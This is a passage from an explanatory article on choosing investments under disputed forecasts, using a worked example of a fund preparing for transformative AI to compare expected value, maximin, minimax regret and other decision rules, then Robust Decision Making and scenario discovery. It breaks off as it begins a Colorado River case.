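# Robust investment under forecast uncertainty

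## The decision problem and a worked example

Robust investment under forecast uncertainty is the study of how to spend a limited budget when forecasts disagree and the money must be committed before anyone can tell which forecast is right. Water agencies face this problem when they build for a climate they cannot predict, and port authorities, airports and armies face versions of it. The methods come from several fields. In the 1980s and 1990s, economists worked out what a firm gives up when it commits money it cannot get back. In the late 1980s, analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, began developing a way to find the weak assumptions in US Army plans. They later used computers to test plans against thousands of possible futures. In this literature, a robust choice performs acceptably across many plausible futures, though it may not be the best in any of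 them.

Anyone preparing for transformative AI, meaning AI that causes civilisation-scale change, faces the same problem. Forecasts of when it will arrive differ widely, and data centres, research institutes and public programmes take years to build.

### One forecast and a commitment nobody can undo

The rail tunnel under the English Channel, which opened in 1994, is a standard example of how wrong demand forecasts can be. Railways, governments, consultants and bidders produced at least a dozen forecasts of its passenger traffic before it opened. According to the *Review of HS1 Demand Forecasts* (2012), commissioned by HS2 Ltd, these early forecasts put Eurostar traffic in 2010 at between 21 and 27 million passengers, but the trains carried 9.5 million.

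The forecasters broadly agreed with each other, but many of them had adjusted earlier work step by step, so the weaknesses of the early models lasted for years. Most also expected travel between Britain and its nearest neighbours to keep growing as it always had, but from the late 1990s it hardly grew at all. The reviewers doubt that anyone could have foreseen this, though they are not disinterested, because they made some of the later forecasts themselves. Accuracy improved with time. A forecast from 1997–98 was 30 percent too high, one from 2000–01 was 13 percent too high, and one from 2004–05, when the tunnel had been open for ten years, was 2 percent too low, partly because two errors cancelled.

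Low traffic was only one of the tunnel's problems. Anguera (2006), in *The Channel Tunnel*, found that the forecasters correctly predicted the tunnel's share of the cross-Channel market but overestimated the size of that market. The operator won its share through a price war with the ferries, so revenue fell far short of the forecast. Construction costs also doubled, for unrelated reasons.

These errors became a disaster because nobody could reverse the decision. A ferry company that overestimates demand can move a ship to another route or sell it, whereas a tunnel has one use in one place. An irreversible cost, or sunk cost, is one the investor cannot recover if the plan is dropped. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a steel plant. Its owner could sell it to another steel company, but if demand for steel has fallen, the plant is worth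 little to the buyer too. Most large investments are at least partly irreversible. Even office equipment and trucks, which any industry can use, resell for well below what they cost.

The usual way to judge an investment starts with discounting, which means counting a future benefit for less than the same benefit today. At a yearly discount rate r, a benefit that arrives in t years counts for its amount divided by (1 + r)^t. At 10 percent, $100 in twenty years is worth about $15 now. The net present value is the sum of the discounted benefits minus the cost, and business schools teach students to invest whenever it is at least zero.

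Pindyck tests this rule on an imaginary factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year for ever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. The average future price is therefore $100, so the discounted income is $1,100 and the net present value is $300. If the price rises, the factory is worth $800 more than it cost. If it falls, the owner loses $200 and cannot resell the factory at full price. The rule is sound if the firm must choose now or never, but it goes wrong when the firm can wait, because it leaves out option value, the extra value of being able to decide later with more information.

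### A fund with one budget

An invented example lets us compare the methods on the same numbers. A public fund has one budget to prepare a country for a new technology, which may arrive early, in the middle of the planning period, or late. Each of these is a future, or scenario, meaning one plausible way the world could turn out. The fund must choose a strategy, which is a complete plan for spending the budget, including what to do later if things change. The first three strategies are as simple as possible, and each commits all the money at once.

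Strategy A is a crash programme that buys equipment and trains specialists quickly. It is excellent if the technology comes soon, but otherwise the equipment ages and the specialists gradually leave. Strategy B is a research institute that takes years to build. It is useless if the technology arrives before the institute opens, and very good if it arrives later. Strategy C pays for general skills and for monitoring the technology's progress, which helps somewhat whenever the technology arrives.

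The payoff is how well a strategy turns out in a given future, measured here in points of public benefit already discounted to the present. Every strategy uses the whole budget, so cost does not affect the comparison.

| Strategy | Early arrival | Middle arrival | Late arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, crash programme | 100 | 30 | 10 |
| B, slow-built research institute | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| C, general skills and monitoring | 45 | 50 | 45 |

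Suppose the fund hires a forecaster, who gives odds of 30 percent for early arrival, 40 for middle and 30 for late. The standard next step is to work out each strategy's expected value, its average payoff weighted by the odds of each future:

- A: 0.3 × 100 + 0.4 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 = 45
- B: 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 60 + 0.3 × 100 = 54
- C: 0.3 × 45 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.3 × 45 = 47

B wins, and by a fair margin. On this forecast the fund should build the institute.

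Suppose the middle future stays at 40 percent but forecasters disagree about the other two. If early arrival has probability p, late arrival has probability 0.6 − p, and the expected values are 18 + 90p for A and 84 − 100p for B. C's expected value is 47 for any p, because C pays 45 in both disputed futures. A and B have equal expected values when 190p = 66, or p ≈ 0.347.

| Odds of early / middle / late (percent) | A | B | C |
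|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 40 / 35 | 40.5 | 59 | 47 |
| 30 / 40 / 30 | 45 | 54 | 47 |
| 35 / 40 / 25 | 49.5 | 49 | 47 |
| 40 / 40 / 20 | 54 | 44 | 47 |

Moving five percentage points from late to early puts the crash programme ahead of the institute, and few forecasters of a new technology could justify choosing 30 percent over 35. C never comes first in this table, and would do so only if the forecaster were fairly confident of the middle future and thought early arrival more likely than late. With probabilities of 25 percent for early, 70 percent for middle and 5 percent for late, for instance, A scores 46.5, B 47 and C 48.5.

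Averaging the forecasters does not help much. If one gives 30, 40 and 30 and another gives 40, 40 and 20, the average is the third row of the table, where A leads B by half a point. That half-point would decide where the entire budget goes, although the crash programme beats the institute by 100 points if the technology comes early and loses by 90 if it comes late.

When A and B are nearly tied on expected value, choosing the wrong one loses almost nothing on average, so the fund need not worry much about the choice. The loss grows a little further from the crossing point. For example, a fund that builds the institute when the odds were really 40, 40 and 20 gives up 10 points out of 54. A small average loss is also less reassuring to this fund than to someone who makes many bets and can offset losses on some with gains on others, because the fund has only one budget and one technology to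 prepare for.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

Whether the fund can find out the right odds depends on what kind of ignorance it faces. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where calculation or past experience gives the spread of outcomes across a group of similar instances, as it does for an insurer covering house fires. He called the rest "uncertainty", usually situations so nearly unique that nobody can group them with similar cases and measure the odds.

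The arrival of a new technology is a case of Knightian uncertainty, and a committee makes it worse, since its members may hold firm and different opinions. Uncertainty is called deep when the parties do not know, or do not agree on, the odds or the model that links actions to results. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) also includes disagreement about how to value the results in its definition.

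A disagreement about value can change the fund's choice even when the odds stay the same. Suppose its analysts discounted benefits at 3 percent a year, and that benefits arrive immediately if the technology is early, after ten years in the middle future and after twenty in the late one. A critic who prefers a 6 percent rate would cut the middle column to about three-quarters of its size and the late column to a little over half. At the original odds of 30, 40 and 30, the scores become roughly 41 for the crash programme, 35 for the institute and 36 for general skills, so the critic would choose the crash programme.

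Marchau and Walker, with two co-authors, rank levels of uncertainty in the opening chapter of the 2019 handbook *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*. Near the bottom are questions such as which supermarket queue to join, where probabilities are good enough to act on. Above that are cases with a few plausible futures and no probabilities, for which they suggest something like leaving an umbrella in the car. They call uncertainty "deep" only at the top, where there are many plausible futures or people know only that they do not know. The fund, with three futures, sits one step below the top. Under the definition that Lempert and co-authors use, however, unresolved disagreement about the probabilities is enough to make uncertainty deep. The three futures are also a simplification of the many that a real fund would face.

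Some decision theorists would object that the distinction matters less than it seems, because a person can always put a number on an opinion. Knight conceded that people facing a single case do this and then treat the number like any other probability. Lempert and colleagues grant in the 2003 book that formal decision analysis is the only logically consistent basis for choosing when its assumptions hold. They object to relying on a single set of odds when several parties must choose together, because each party knows which assumptions favour which policy and can be expected to pick the odds that suit its existing position. A member of the fund's board who wants the crash programme needs only to argue for 35 percent. This seems to be the stronger part of the case against a single set of odds, since it does not depend on whether subjective probabilities make sense for one person.

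A 2007 debate in the US Congress shows how much can depend on one contested number. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, and Congress created a federal guarantee for very large losses. When the guarantee came up for renewal, members wanted to know whether it cost taxpayers money or saved it. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost money, both assuming that a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack.

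Nobody could know how much of the uninsured losses the government would compensate. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how a RAND team varied that amount from none to all of the losses, along with 16 other uncertain quantities. The two that mattered most were the amount of compensation and the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, about twice the losses from September 11. At almost any level of compensation above zero, the law saved taxpayers money. Congress renewed it. The account comes from RAND itself and may overstate its influence on the vote, but that would not change the calculated savings. Two agencies had assumed a convenient value for an unknown quantity, and that assumption had determined their answer.

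Lempert and colleagues call the usual procedure "predict-then-act" and say it can fail in two ways when predictions are disputed. The parties may argue about the forecast and never get to the plan, or they may agree on a forecast and trust it too much. The fund's board, for example, could spend a year debating whether the chance of early arrival is 30 or 35 percent, or it could accept 30 and put all its money into an institute that is worth nothing if the technology comes early.

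### Two ways of coping

More elaborate methods take time and money, and the benefits do not always justify this. Marchau and Walker think they are worthwhile when the uncertainty is deep, there are many possible courses of action, and the system is too complicated for experts to judge the results unaided. If the odds are well understood or there are few options, the ordinary calculation is enough.

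Where it is inadequate, planners have several options. They can prepare for the worst case, which is expensive and may still leave them unprepared for a surprise, or they can accept some damage and concentrate on recovering quickly. In *Adapt or Perish*, Walker, Haasnoot and Kwakkel (2013) prefer two other options, which they call static and dynamic robustness. Their reason is that a plan tuned to the most likely future can deteriorate quickly when events depart from it only slightly, which is similar to the lesson of the fund's table.

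Static robustness means choosing an option that does well enough whichever future arrives. For the fund, this points to general skills and monitoring, which scores 45, 50 or 45 depending on the future. On the first forecaster's odds, its expected value is 7 points lower than the institute's, but the fund cannot end up with nothing. Whether that protection is worth 7 points depends on which of several decision rules the fund uses. One is based on regret, the gap between a choice's score and the score of the best choice in the same future.

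Dynamic robustness means being able to change course later. The fund might pay for skills and monitoring now, hold back part of the budget, and decide in advance what evidence would lead it to spend the rest on a crash programme or an institute. This works only if the money is still available when the evidence arrives, and if a crash programme started then can be ready in time.

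## Rules for choosing when the odds are disputed

A decision rule is a procedure for choosing a strategy from a table of payoffs. Nearly all decision theorists accept the first step, which is to discard any strategy if another does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. After that, Manski (2019) writes in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, there is no clearly best way to choose. The first step eliminates none of the fund's strategies, because the crash programme (A) does best if the technology arrives early, the institute (B) does best in the middle and late futures, and general skills (C) beats B in the early future and A in the other two.

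### Five rules on one table

Let w(x, s) be the payoff of strategy x in future s, and p(s) the probability of that future. The expected-value rule is to choose the strategy with the largest sum of p(s) × w(x, s) over all futures. Mathematicians developed the idea in the seventeenth century for games of chance. With the first forecaster's odds of 30, 40 and 30 percent, the rule gives B, as before. The other four rules need no odds.

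Abraham Wald studied the rule now known as maximin, under which an investor chooses the strategy x whose worst payoff, min over s of w(x, s), is largest. The worst payoffs are 10 for A, 0 for B and 45 for C, so the fund chooses C.

The statistician Leonard Savage thought this far too pessimistic and in 1951 proposed an alternative, minimax regret. The regret of strategy x in future s is the best payoff available in that future minus the payoff of x: r(x, s) = max over y of w(y, s) − w(x, s). The rule is to choose the strategy whose largest regret across all futures is smallest.

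| Strategy | Regret if early | Regret if middle | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, crash programme | 0 | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| B, research institute | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| C, general skills | 55 | 10 | 55 | 55 |

This also leads to C, but the agreement is partly coincidence. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the two rules, which give the same choice only in special cases.

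The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951. Each strategy scores α × its best payoff + (1 − α) × its worst, where α runs from 0 for a complete pessimist to 1 for a complete optimist. At α = ½, A scores 55, B 50 and C 47.5, so the fund runs the crash programme. The highest-scoring strategy changes from C to A at α ≈ 0.41, but the rule doesn't help a board choose α. The rule also ignores payoffs between the extremes, so B's payoff of 60 in the middle future could rise to 99 without changing its score.

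Satisficing is the economist Herbert Simon's 1950s term for settling on an option that is good enough. In the version used here, the fund sets a threshold t and chooses the strategy with w(x, s) ≥ t in the most futures. With a threshold of 40, C passes in all three futures, B in two and A in one, so the fund chooses C. Raising the threshold to 46 changes the choice to B, because C then passes only in the middle future.

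| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, odds 30/40/30 | 45 | 54 | 47 | B |
| Maximin (worst payoff) | 10 | 0 | 45 | C |
| Minimax regret (largest regret, lower is better) | 90 | 100 | 55 | C |
| Hurwicz, α = ½ | 55 | 50 | 47.5 | A |
| Satisficing (futures with at least 40) | 1 | 2 | 3 | C |

Strategy C ranks first under three of the five rules, but this is weak evidence for it because all three penalise bad outcomes and differ mainly in how they measure them. Each strategy wins under some reasonable rule, so a board that cannot agree on the odds may end up disagreeing about which rule to use.

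The choice between B and C also depends on the definition of robustness. Lempert (2014), in *Embedding (some) benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty*, gives two. The first is satisficing over a wide range of futures, which favours C. The second is giving up some of the best possible performance for less sensitivity to broken assumptions. B could meet the second, because it has the highest expected value on the first forecast and still scores 44 if the odds of early arrival are really 40 percent.

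### Ellsberg's urn and sets of odds

The rules so far treat the odds as either fully known or fully unknown, but the fund's board members accept 40 percent for the middle future and argue about the rest. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described a similar situation in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. A player can bet on either red or black to win $100. The player then makes a separate choice between a bet that pays on red or yellow and one that pays on black or yellow.

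Many people bet on red in the first choice and on black-or-yellow in the second. No single set of odds can justify both bets. Preferring red to black means thinking red is more likely. Yellow pays either way in the second choice, so preferring black-or-yellow means thinking black is more likely than red. Both favoured bets have known odds, one in three and two in three. Economists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion.

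In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a rule that accounts for these bets. The decision-maker considers a set P of probability distributions, works out each option's expected value under every distribution in P, and chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. In symbols, the chosen x maximises min over p in P of Σ p(s) × w(x, s). For the urn, P contains every mix from no black balls to 60. The lowest expected value is $33 for red, $0 for black, $33 for red-or-yellow and $67 for black-or-yellow, so the rule selects red over black and black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow, as many people do.

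Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms, which are conditions that a person's preferences should satisfy. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (2016) restates them. The important one, uncertainty aversion, requires that a person who finds two options equally good like a mixture of them at least as much as either alone. For example, someone who tosses a fair coin to decide between betting on black and betting on yellow has a one-in-three chance of winning, whatever the split between black and yellow in the urn.

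The fund could hedge in the same way if payoffs grew in proportion to spending. Splitting the budget equally between A and B would score 50, 45 and 55 in the three futures. With the middle future at 40 percent, the average is between 48 and 51 points, depending on how the remaining probability is split between early and late. That is always higher than C's 47, and the largest regret is 50, compared with 55 for C. But payoffs may not be proportional to spending, since a research institute with half its funding may never open.

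With all-or-nothing strategies, the choice depends on how widely the board members disagree. If they put early arrival anywhere from 20 to 40 percent, the lowest expected values are 36 for A, 44 for B and 47 for C, and the fund chooses C. If the range narrows to between 25 and 35 percent, B's lowest value rises to 49 and the fund chooses B. It prefers B to C whenever everyone agrees that early arrival is less than 37 percent likely. The board may still disagree about the range, but a range is easier to agree on than a single number. The rule is equivalent to maximizing expected value when the set contains a single distribution, and to maximin when it contains every possible distribution.

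*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people choose this way by reanalysing an experiment in which 154 people divided money among three outcomes. The subjects knew that one outcome had a probability of one third, but not how the other two shared the rest. As a group, their choices fitted expected utility, the standard theory with a single set of odds, about as well as choices in a matching experiment where the experimenters announced all the odds. Individuals varied much more. A model that weights the worst and best cases, a close relative of Hurwicz's rule, better explained the choices of 43 percent of the subjects, while one fixed set of odds better explained those of 45 percent. The best-fitting weight on the worst case was typically just above one half, which indicates mild ambiguity aversion.

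A laboratory finding about small sums suggests that a board will probably include people who treat unknown odds differently, and that some of its arguments about what the odds are will really be about how to choose when they are unknown. The finding cannot establish how a public fund ought to choose.

### How one remote future can decide everything

Maximin ignores odds, which has the awkward consequence that a very unlikely future can determine the choice. Suppose an analyst adds a fourth future to the fund's table, a war that ruins nearly everything whatever the fund does. In it, A scores 3 points, B scores 1 and C scores 2. The worst scores are now 3 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C, so a fund that follows maximin drops C and spends its whole budget on the crash programme. It switches because of a one-point difference in a future that might have odds of one in a million.

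Anderson and Zachary (2022) discuss this problem in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* and think it is one reason planners find regret attractive. Under minimax regret, the war doesn't change the choice of C, because the regrets in it are 0, 2 and 1, far below the largest regrets elsewhere. Regret also removes costs that the decision cannot affect. For example, an electricity planner choosing how much generating capacity to build may face futures with and without a large hydrogen network for home heating. The cost of that network would weigh heavily in a worst-case comparison of total costs, though it doesn't depend on how much capacity the planner builds.

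Anderson and Zachary also compared the rules by simulation, drawing random costs between 0 and 1 for three options in two equally likely scenarios. Planners who minimised the worst cost paid 0.343 on average, and those who minimised the largest regret paid 0.329. Planners who knew that the scenarios were equally likely and chose the option with the lowest average cost would have paid 0.325. In this test, minimax regret therefore achieved most of the saving that knowing the odds would have allowed over minimising the worst cost. However, the test has only two scenarios, and neither is unlikely.

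An extreme future can still determine the regret rule's choice if one strategy does very well in it. If the fund adds an "immediate arrival" future in which A pays 140, C pays 45 and B pays nothing, C's largest regret rises to 95 while A's stays at 90. The fund then switches to the crash programme, however unlikely immediate arrival may be. Anderson and Zachary prove that when a planner sets n quantities, such as the capacities of n plants, under a minimax rule, at most n + 1 of the scenarios determine the plan. With two plants, that is at most three scenarios, even if the analysts prepared a hundred. In the fund's original table, the middle future does not affect the regret comparison.

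Minimax rules often seem to replace an arbitrary choice of probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. This weakens a common argument for using them in the public sector, where officials like a clear procedure that gives nobody grounds to suspect favouritism, because whoever lists the scenarios has a good deal of power over the result. Satisficing has a similar fault, since splitting one future into several similar ones gives it more weight.

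### An option that nobody chooses

Minimax regret has another problem that maximin does not. Suppose someone proposes strategy D, a large demonstration project timed for the middle of the planning period. It yields 20 points if the technology arrives early and 160 if it arrives mid-period, but leaves the public 20 points worse off if it arrives late. Adding D raises the best available payoff in the middle future from 60 to 160, which increases every existing strategy's regret there by 100 points.

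| Strategy | Regret if early | Regret if middle | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, crash programme | 0 | 130 | 90 | 130 |
| B, research institute | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| C, general skills | 55 | 110 | 55 | 110 |
| D, demonstration project | 80 | 0 | 120 | 120 |

Before D appeared, the fund would have put its whole budget into C. With D on the list it chooses B instead, which is strange because it rejects D and nothing about B or C has changed. Decision theorists say that minimax regret violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. D is a reasonable proposal, since at the first forecaster's odds its expected value is 64, the highest of the four. A fund that maximized expected value at those odds would choose it.

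The problem already arises with the original three strategies. If the fund considers only A and C, their largest regrets are 35 and 55, and it chooses A. If it considers only B and C, their largest regrets are 45 and 55, and it chooses B. The fund chooses general skills (C) only when both A and B are also available, so a board that removed either one while drawing up a shortlist would change the outcome.

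Minimax regret can even produce a cycle when strategies are compared in pairs. It favours D over A (maximum regret of 80 against 130), A over B (90 against 100) and B over D (100 against 120). A chair who compared two strategies at a time and eliminated the loser could make any of the three win by choosing the order.

Anderson and Zachary point out that when firms compete for public contracts, this lets a firm game the process by submitting a proposal to change the comparison between others. However, an added option can change the choice only if it has the highest payoff in at least one future. *Maximin Safety* (2015) concludes from this that minimax regret is immune to the decoy effect, in which a seller steers customers toward a product by placing a plainly inferior one beside it. The fund can partly protect itself by closely examining any proposal with the highest payoff in some future,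 in this case by asking where D's 160 came from.

In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff considered it a very serious defect of minimax regret that an undesirable option can influence the choice among the rest. Manski answers that Chernoff offered an intuition but no argument, and that the defect matters only if it reduces the welfare the planner achieves. If minimax regret gives a unique choice, no other option is at least as good in every future and better in one. This answer works for a lone planner with a fixed list of options. It is less convincing for a public body that takes proposals from interested parties, who can add options to suit themselves.

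Under some other rules, adding or removing options never changes the order of the rest. An option's expected value, worst payoff or Hurwicz score depends only on its own row of the table, and *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains that the same is true of its score under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule.

### The Bayesian objection

The strongest argument against choosing without odds comes from Savage, who had proposed minimax regret in 1951. In 1954 he showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms chooses as if they were maximising expected value, using one set of probabilities and one scale of value. People who make consistent choices in this sense therefore act on implied odds, even if they say they have no view of them. Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, conclude that people should state their odds so that others can criticise them. A rule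 that implies no odds must break at least one of the axioms in some cases, as the fund's circular preferences do.

The objection matters for the fund. Given the stated payoffs, C has the highest expected value only if the middle future is at least 57 percent likely and the late future at most 14 percent. A board that chooses C is acting as if it believed this, though perhaps no member does.

A Bayesian can instead account explicitly for the fund's dislike of risk. Suppose the board values a strategy by the square root of its points, so that going from 0 to 25 counts as much as going from 25 to 100. At odds of 30, 40 and 30 percent, C then scores 6.9 and the others 6.1 each. C also leads if the odds of early arrival are 25 percent or 40 percent, though only narrowly at 40. The fund can therefore justify its safe choice with ordinary expected utility, even though the odds are disputed, and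 needs no special rule. Anderson and Zachary show that maximin is the limit of this approach as risk aversion grows without bound.

Defenders of the other rules reply that the axioms are less compelling than they look, since people who think carefully about Ellsberg's urn often keep their choices after someone explains the conflict. The economists Takashi Hayashi and Jörg Stoye, among others, have also proposed different sets of axioms that lead to regret rules instead. Anderson and Zachary add that Savage's theorem requires an infinite number of futures, and that many later versions require preferences between lotteries over actions, which fits infrastructure planning badly. A reasonable person may therefore reject the axioms, but choosing in a circle can still do harm.

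A more practical reply is to use whatever the group does agree on without inventing the rest. Anderson and Zachary suggest letting planners fix only the order of the odds, for instance that an extreme scenario is less likely than the core scenario beside it. Suppose the fund's board agrees only that the middle future is at least as likely as either of the others. The fund can then find each strategy's largest expected regret across all the odds that fit this agreement, and choose the strategy for which it is smallest. With all four strategies on the table, the largest values are 130 for A, 100 for B, 110 for C and 67 for D, so the fund chooses D and the strange switch from C to B disappears. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule with the same set of odds also leads to D, so the shared judgement about likelihood matters more here than the choice between rules.

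Lempert's reply returns to the difficulty groups have in agreeing on a forecast. Savage's theorem describes one person's preferences, but a board has several members with different beliefs. Settling on a single forecast also discards information, because members see only the conclusion someone drew from the evidence and can no longer judge the evidence themselves. Lempert recommends seeking agreement on the decision first, by finding out which disagreements about the odds would change it. The fund's members could learn that they need to debate only whether the chance of early arrival is above 37 percent, not whether it is 28 or 31 percent.

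Together these replies seem to justify leaving some odds open when a group must choose, but they do not justify ignoring odds the group agrees on, which plain maximin and plain minimax regret both require.

Ignoring odds also makes it hard to learn. If monitoring shows that late arrival has become very unlikely, a Bayesian lowers its probability and recalculates. Under minimax regret, the fund stays with C until someone removes late arrival from the list of futures, then switches to A. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) proposes a middle course that weights each future by the degree to which it belongs on the list. In the simplest version, the fund would multiply each regret by the weight of that future. A weight of one half on late arrival would cut A's largest regret to 45 and make A the choice. But the proposal does not use new data to revise the weights,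 because the planner chooses a whole procedure before seeing any data. Someone must also choose the weights, and a sceptic might ask how they differ from odds.

### Minimising regret and maximising impact

The philosopher Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, criticised decisions based on regret in *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026. His example is a book, which takes about five years to go from first idea to real influence. If transformative AI arrived while the publisher was still typesetting the manuscript, the author would bitterly regret the lost time. Ord thinks people who work on AI avoid long projects because they anticipate this regret, when they should compare expected values. He says no textbook on rationality recommends basing a choice on whether there is some chance of feeling "like a chump".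 A long project can be worth doing despite a fair chance that events overtake it, if it would achieve several times as much as a shorter one when they do not.

This seems correct as a criticism of how people behave, but it does not apply directly to Savage's minimax regret rule. Suppose a short project is worth 1 either way, while a long one is worth 10 if there is time and 0 if AI arrives first, which has a 20 percent chance. The expected values are 1 for the short project and 8 for the long one. The long project's largest regret is 1, if AI arrives first, and the short project's is 9, if there is time. Minimax regret therefore also leads to the long project. The cautious author in Ord's example counts the regret of wasted effort but not the regret of never having tried. Among the formal rules, maximin is the one that leads to the short project.

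In other cases, Savage's minimax regret rule and expected value favour different projects. If the long project is worth only 1.8, its expected value is 1.44, still higher than the short project's, but minimax regret favours the short one. If the long project is worth 10 but AI has a 95 percent chance of arriving first, expected value favours the short project and minimax regret the long one. So Ord's distinction between minimising regret and maximising impact also holds for the formal rule, but the rule can be too bold as well as too cautious.

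Maximising expected impact is reasonable for someone whose project is one among many, since gains and losses largely offset each other. The author in Ord's example is in that position, and so is a foundation that makes hundreds of small grants. The odds need only be good enough to rank the options, and in Ord's example they could be far off without changing the answer.

Limiting regret makes more sense for a body that faces one large, irreversible decision and whose members sincerely disagree about the odds. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) interprets a policy's largest regret as the most that a policymaker could have to pay in compensation for not having chosen the best policy. That figure is useful to a government that has to answer to the people it failed to prepare, but it may mean very little to a private donor who owes nobody an explanation.

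The fund has a single budget and a divided board, so it has a fair case for choosing general skills, which caps its regret at 55. That choice lowers expected value by 7 points, or by 12 if early arrival is only 25 percent likely.

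## Testing a plan against many simulated futures

Every decision rule needs a completed table of payoffs. The fund's table had nine numbers covering three futures, but a water agency's results depend on rainfall, population, prices and the rules for sharing a river, which combine in thousands of ways. Analysts therefore build a computer model that calculates how a plan performs under any set of assumptions. They run it many times, mainly to find the conditions in which a plan fails rather than the plan that does best on average.

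### Robust Decision Making

The best-known method of this kind is Robust Decision Making (RDM), which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed at RAND. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes it as a combination of decision analysis, scenarios, exploratory modelling and assumption-based planning, the RAND technique for finding weak assumptions in Army plans. In exploratory modelling, which Bankes set out in 1993, each run of the model shows only what follows from one set of assumptions and is not treated as a forecast. The analyst learns from the pattern across many runs.

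Analysts begin by framing the decision with the people who will make it or live with it. Together they list the uncertainties they cannot control, the actions they could take, the relationships that connect actions to results, and the measures they will use to judge those results. For the fund, the uncertainties would include the year the technology arrives and how long an institute takes to build. Board members who disagree about the odds can usually agree on such a list, because they can include a possible future without agreeing that it is likely.

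Next, the analysts run each strategy through a large set of futures. They cannot test every combination, since ten uncertainties with ten values each would give ten billion. Analysts often use Latin hypercube sampling instead, which divides each quantity's range into equal slices and draws the futures so that every slice appears exactly once. A sample of 300 then covers each range evenly, though it misses most combinations. In a 2016 study of policies for spreading clean energy technology, Edmundo Molina-Perez used such a sample to cover seven uncertain features of the technologies. He combined it with 12 climate scenarios to test each policy in 3,600 futures.

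The analysts then define failure, either as missing a fixed requirement, such as a minimum reservoir level, or as exceeding a limit on regret. They look for common features in the runs where a strategy fails, and revise the strategy. The revision can add a hedging action, which improves results if the bad conditions arrive, or a shaping action, which makes those conditions less likely. If the fund's institute fails whenever construction is delayed, the fund could hedge by starting a small team in rented offices, or make delays less likely by securing planning permission early. The analysts test the revised strategy against the same futures and any new ones that a sceptic thinks would make it fail.

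At the end, the analysts show what each remaining strategy costs, how often it fails and under which conditions, usually without ranking the strategies. They can then ask how likely the bad conditions would have to be for the safer plan to be worth its extra cost. For the fund's board, that probability was the 37 percent threshold for early arrival.

Lempert illustrates the whole process with a search for a mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies. Lempert (2025) uses the same case in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* and argues that people can manage uncertainty through their choices, without relying on science to remove it first.

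### Scenario discovery

Traditionally a group of people writes scenarios by imagining a few interesting futures. In scenario discovery the analyst starts from one plan, and an algorithm searches the runs for a short description of the cases in which that plan fails. Two numbers measure how good a description is:

- Coverage = failing runs that fit the description ÷ all failing runs
- Density = failing runs that fit the description ÷ all runs that fit the description

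For example, suppose the technology may reach the fund's country in any even-numbered year from 2 to 20, and the institute may take any whole number of years from 3 to 12 to build. That makes 10 × 10 = 100 futures. The institute needs two years after opening to be of any use, so it fails if the technology arrives sooner than that, which happens in 40 of the 100 futures.

| Description of the failures | Runs that fit | Of which fail | Coverage | Density |
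|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival by year 4 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 100% |
| Arrival by year 6 | 30 | 28 | 70% | 93% |
| Arrival by year 8, and construction takes 5 years or more | 32 | 30 | 75% | 94% |
| Arrival by year 10 | 50 | 38 | 95% | 76% |

Every future that fits the first description is a failure, but half the failures don't fit it. The last description covers nearly all the failures, but the institute works in about a quarter of the futures that fit it. The third does better than the second on both measures but has one more condition, and a board might reasonably prefer the second because it is shorter and its members will remember it.

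Analysts often use an algorithm called the Patient Rule Induction Method. It begins with a box that contains every run and peels away thin slices, each time removing the one that most increases the share of failures among the remaining runs. This produces a series of smaller boxes, and the analyst must choose where to stop. The most useful result is often the list of uncertainties that turn out not to matter. In RAND's study of terrorism insurance, two of 17 uncertain quantities largely determined which runs failed.

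Coverage and density are not probabilities. The institute fails in 40 percent of these runs partly because the analysts ended the range of arrival dates at year 20. If they extended it to year 40 in the same steps, there would be 200 futures and still 40 failures, so the failure rate would drop to 20 percent with no change to the institute. The coverage and density in the table would stay the same, since none of the added futures fails or fits any of the four descriptions. This is a good reason to pay more attention to the conditions in which a plan fails than to how often it fails.

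### The Colorado River

The Colorado River provides water and power to nearly 40 million people and irrigates more than 4.5 million acres of farmland. A 1922 agreement divides 15 million acre-feet of its water a year between four upstream and three downstream states. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) A treaty promises Mexico another 1.5 million acre-feet. In 2010 the seven states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river with them, began a study of the next fifty years. The Bureau first asked RAND to try RDM on the river and then used the method for the main analysis.

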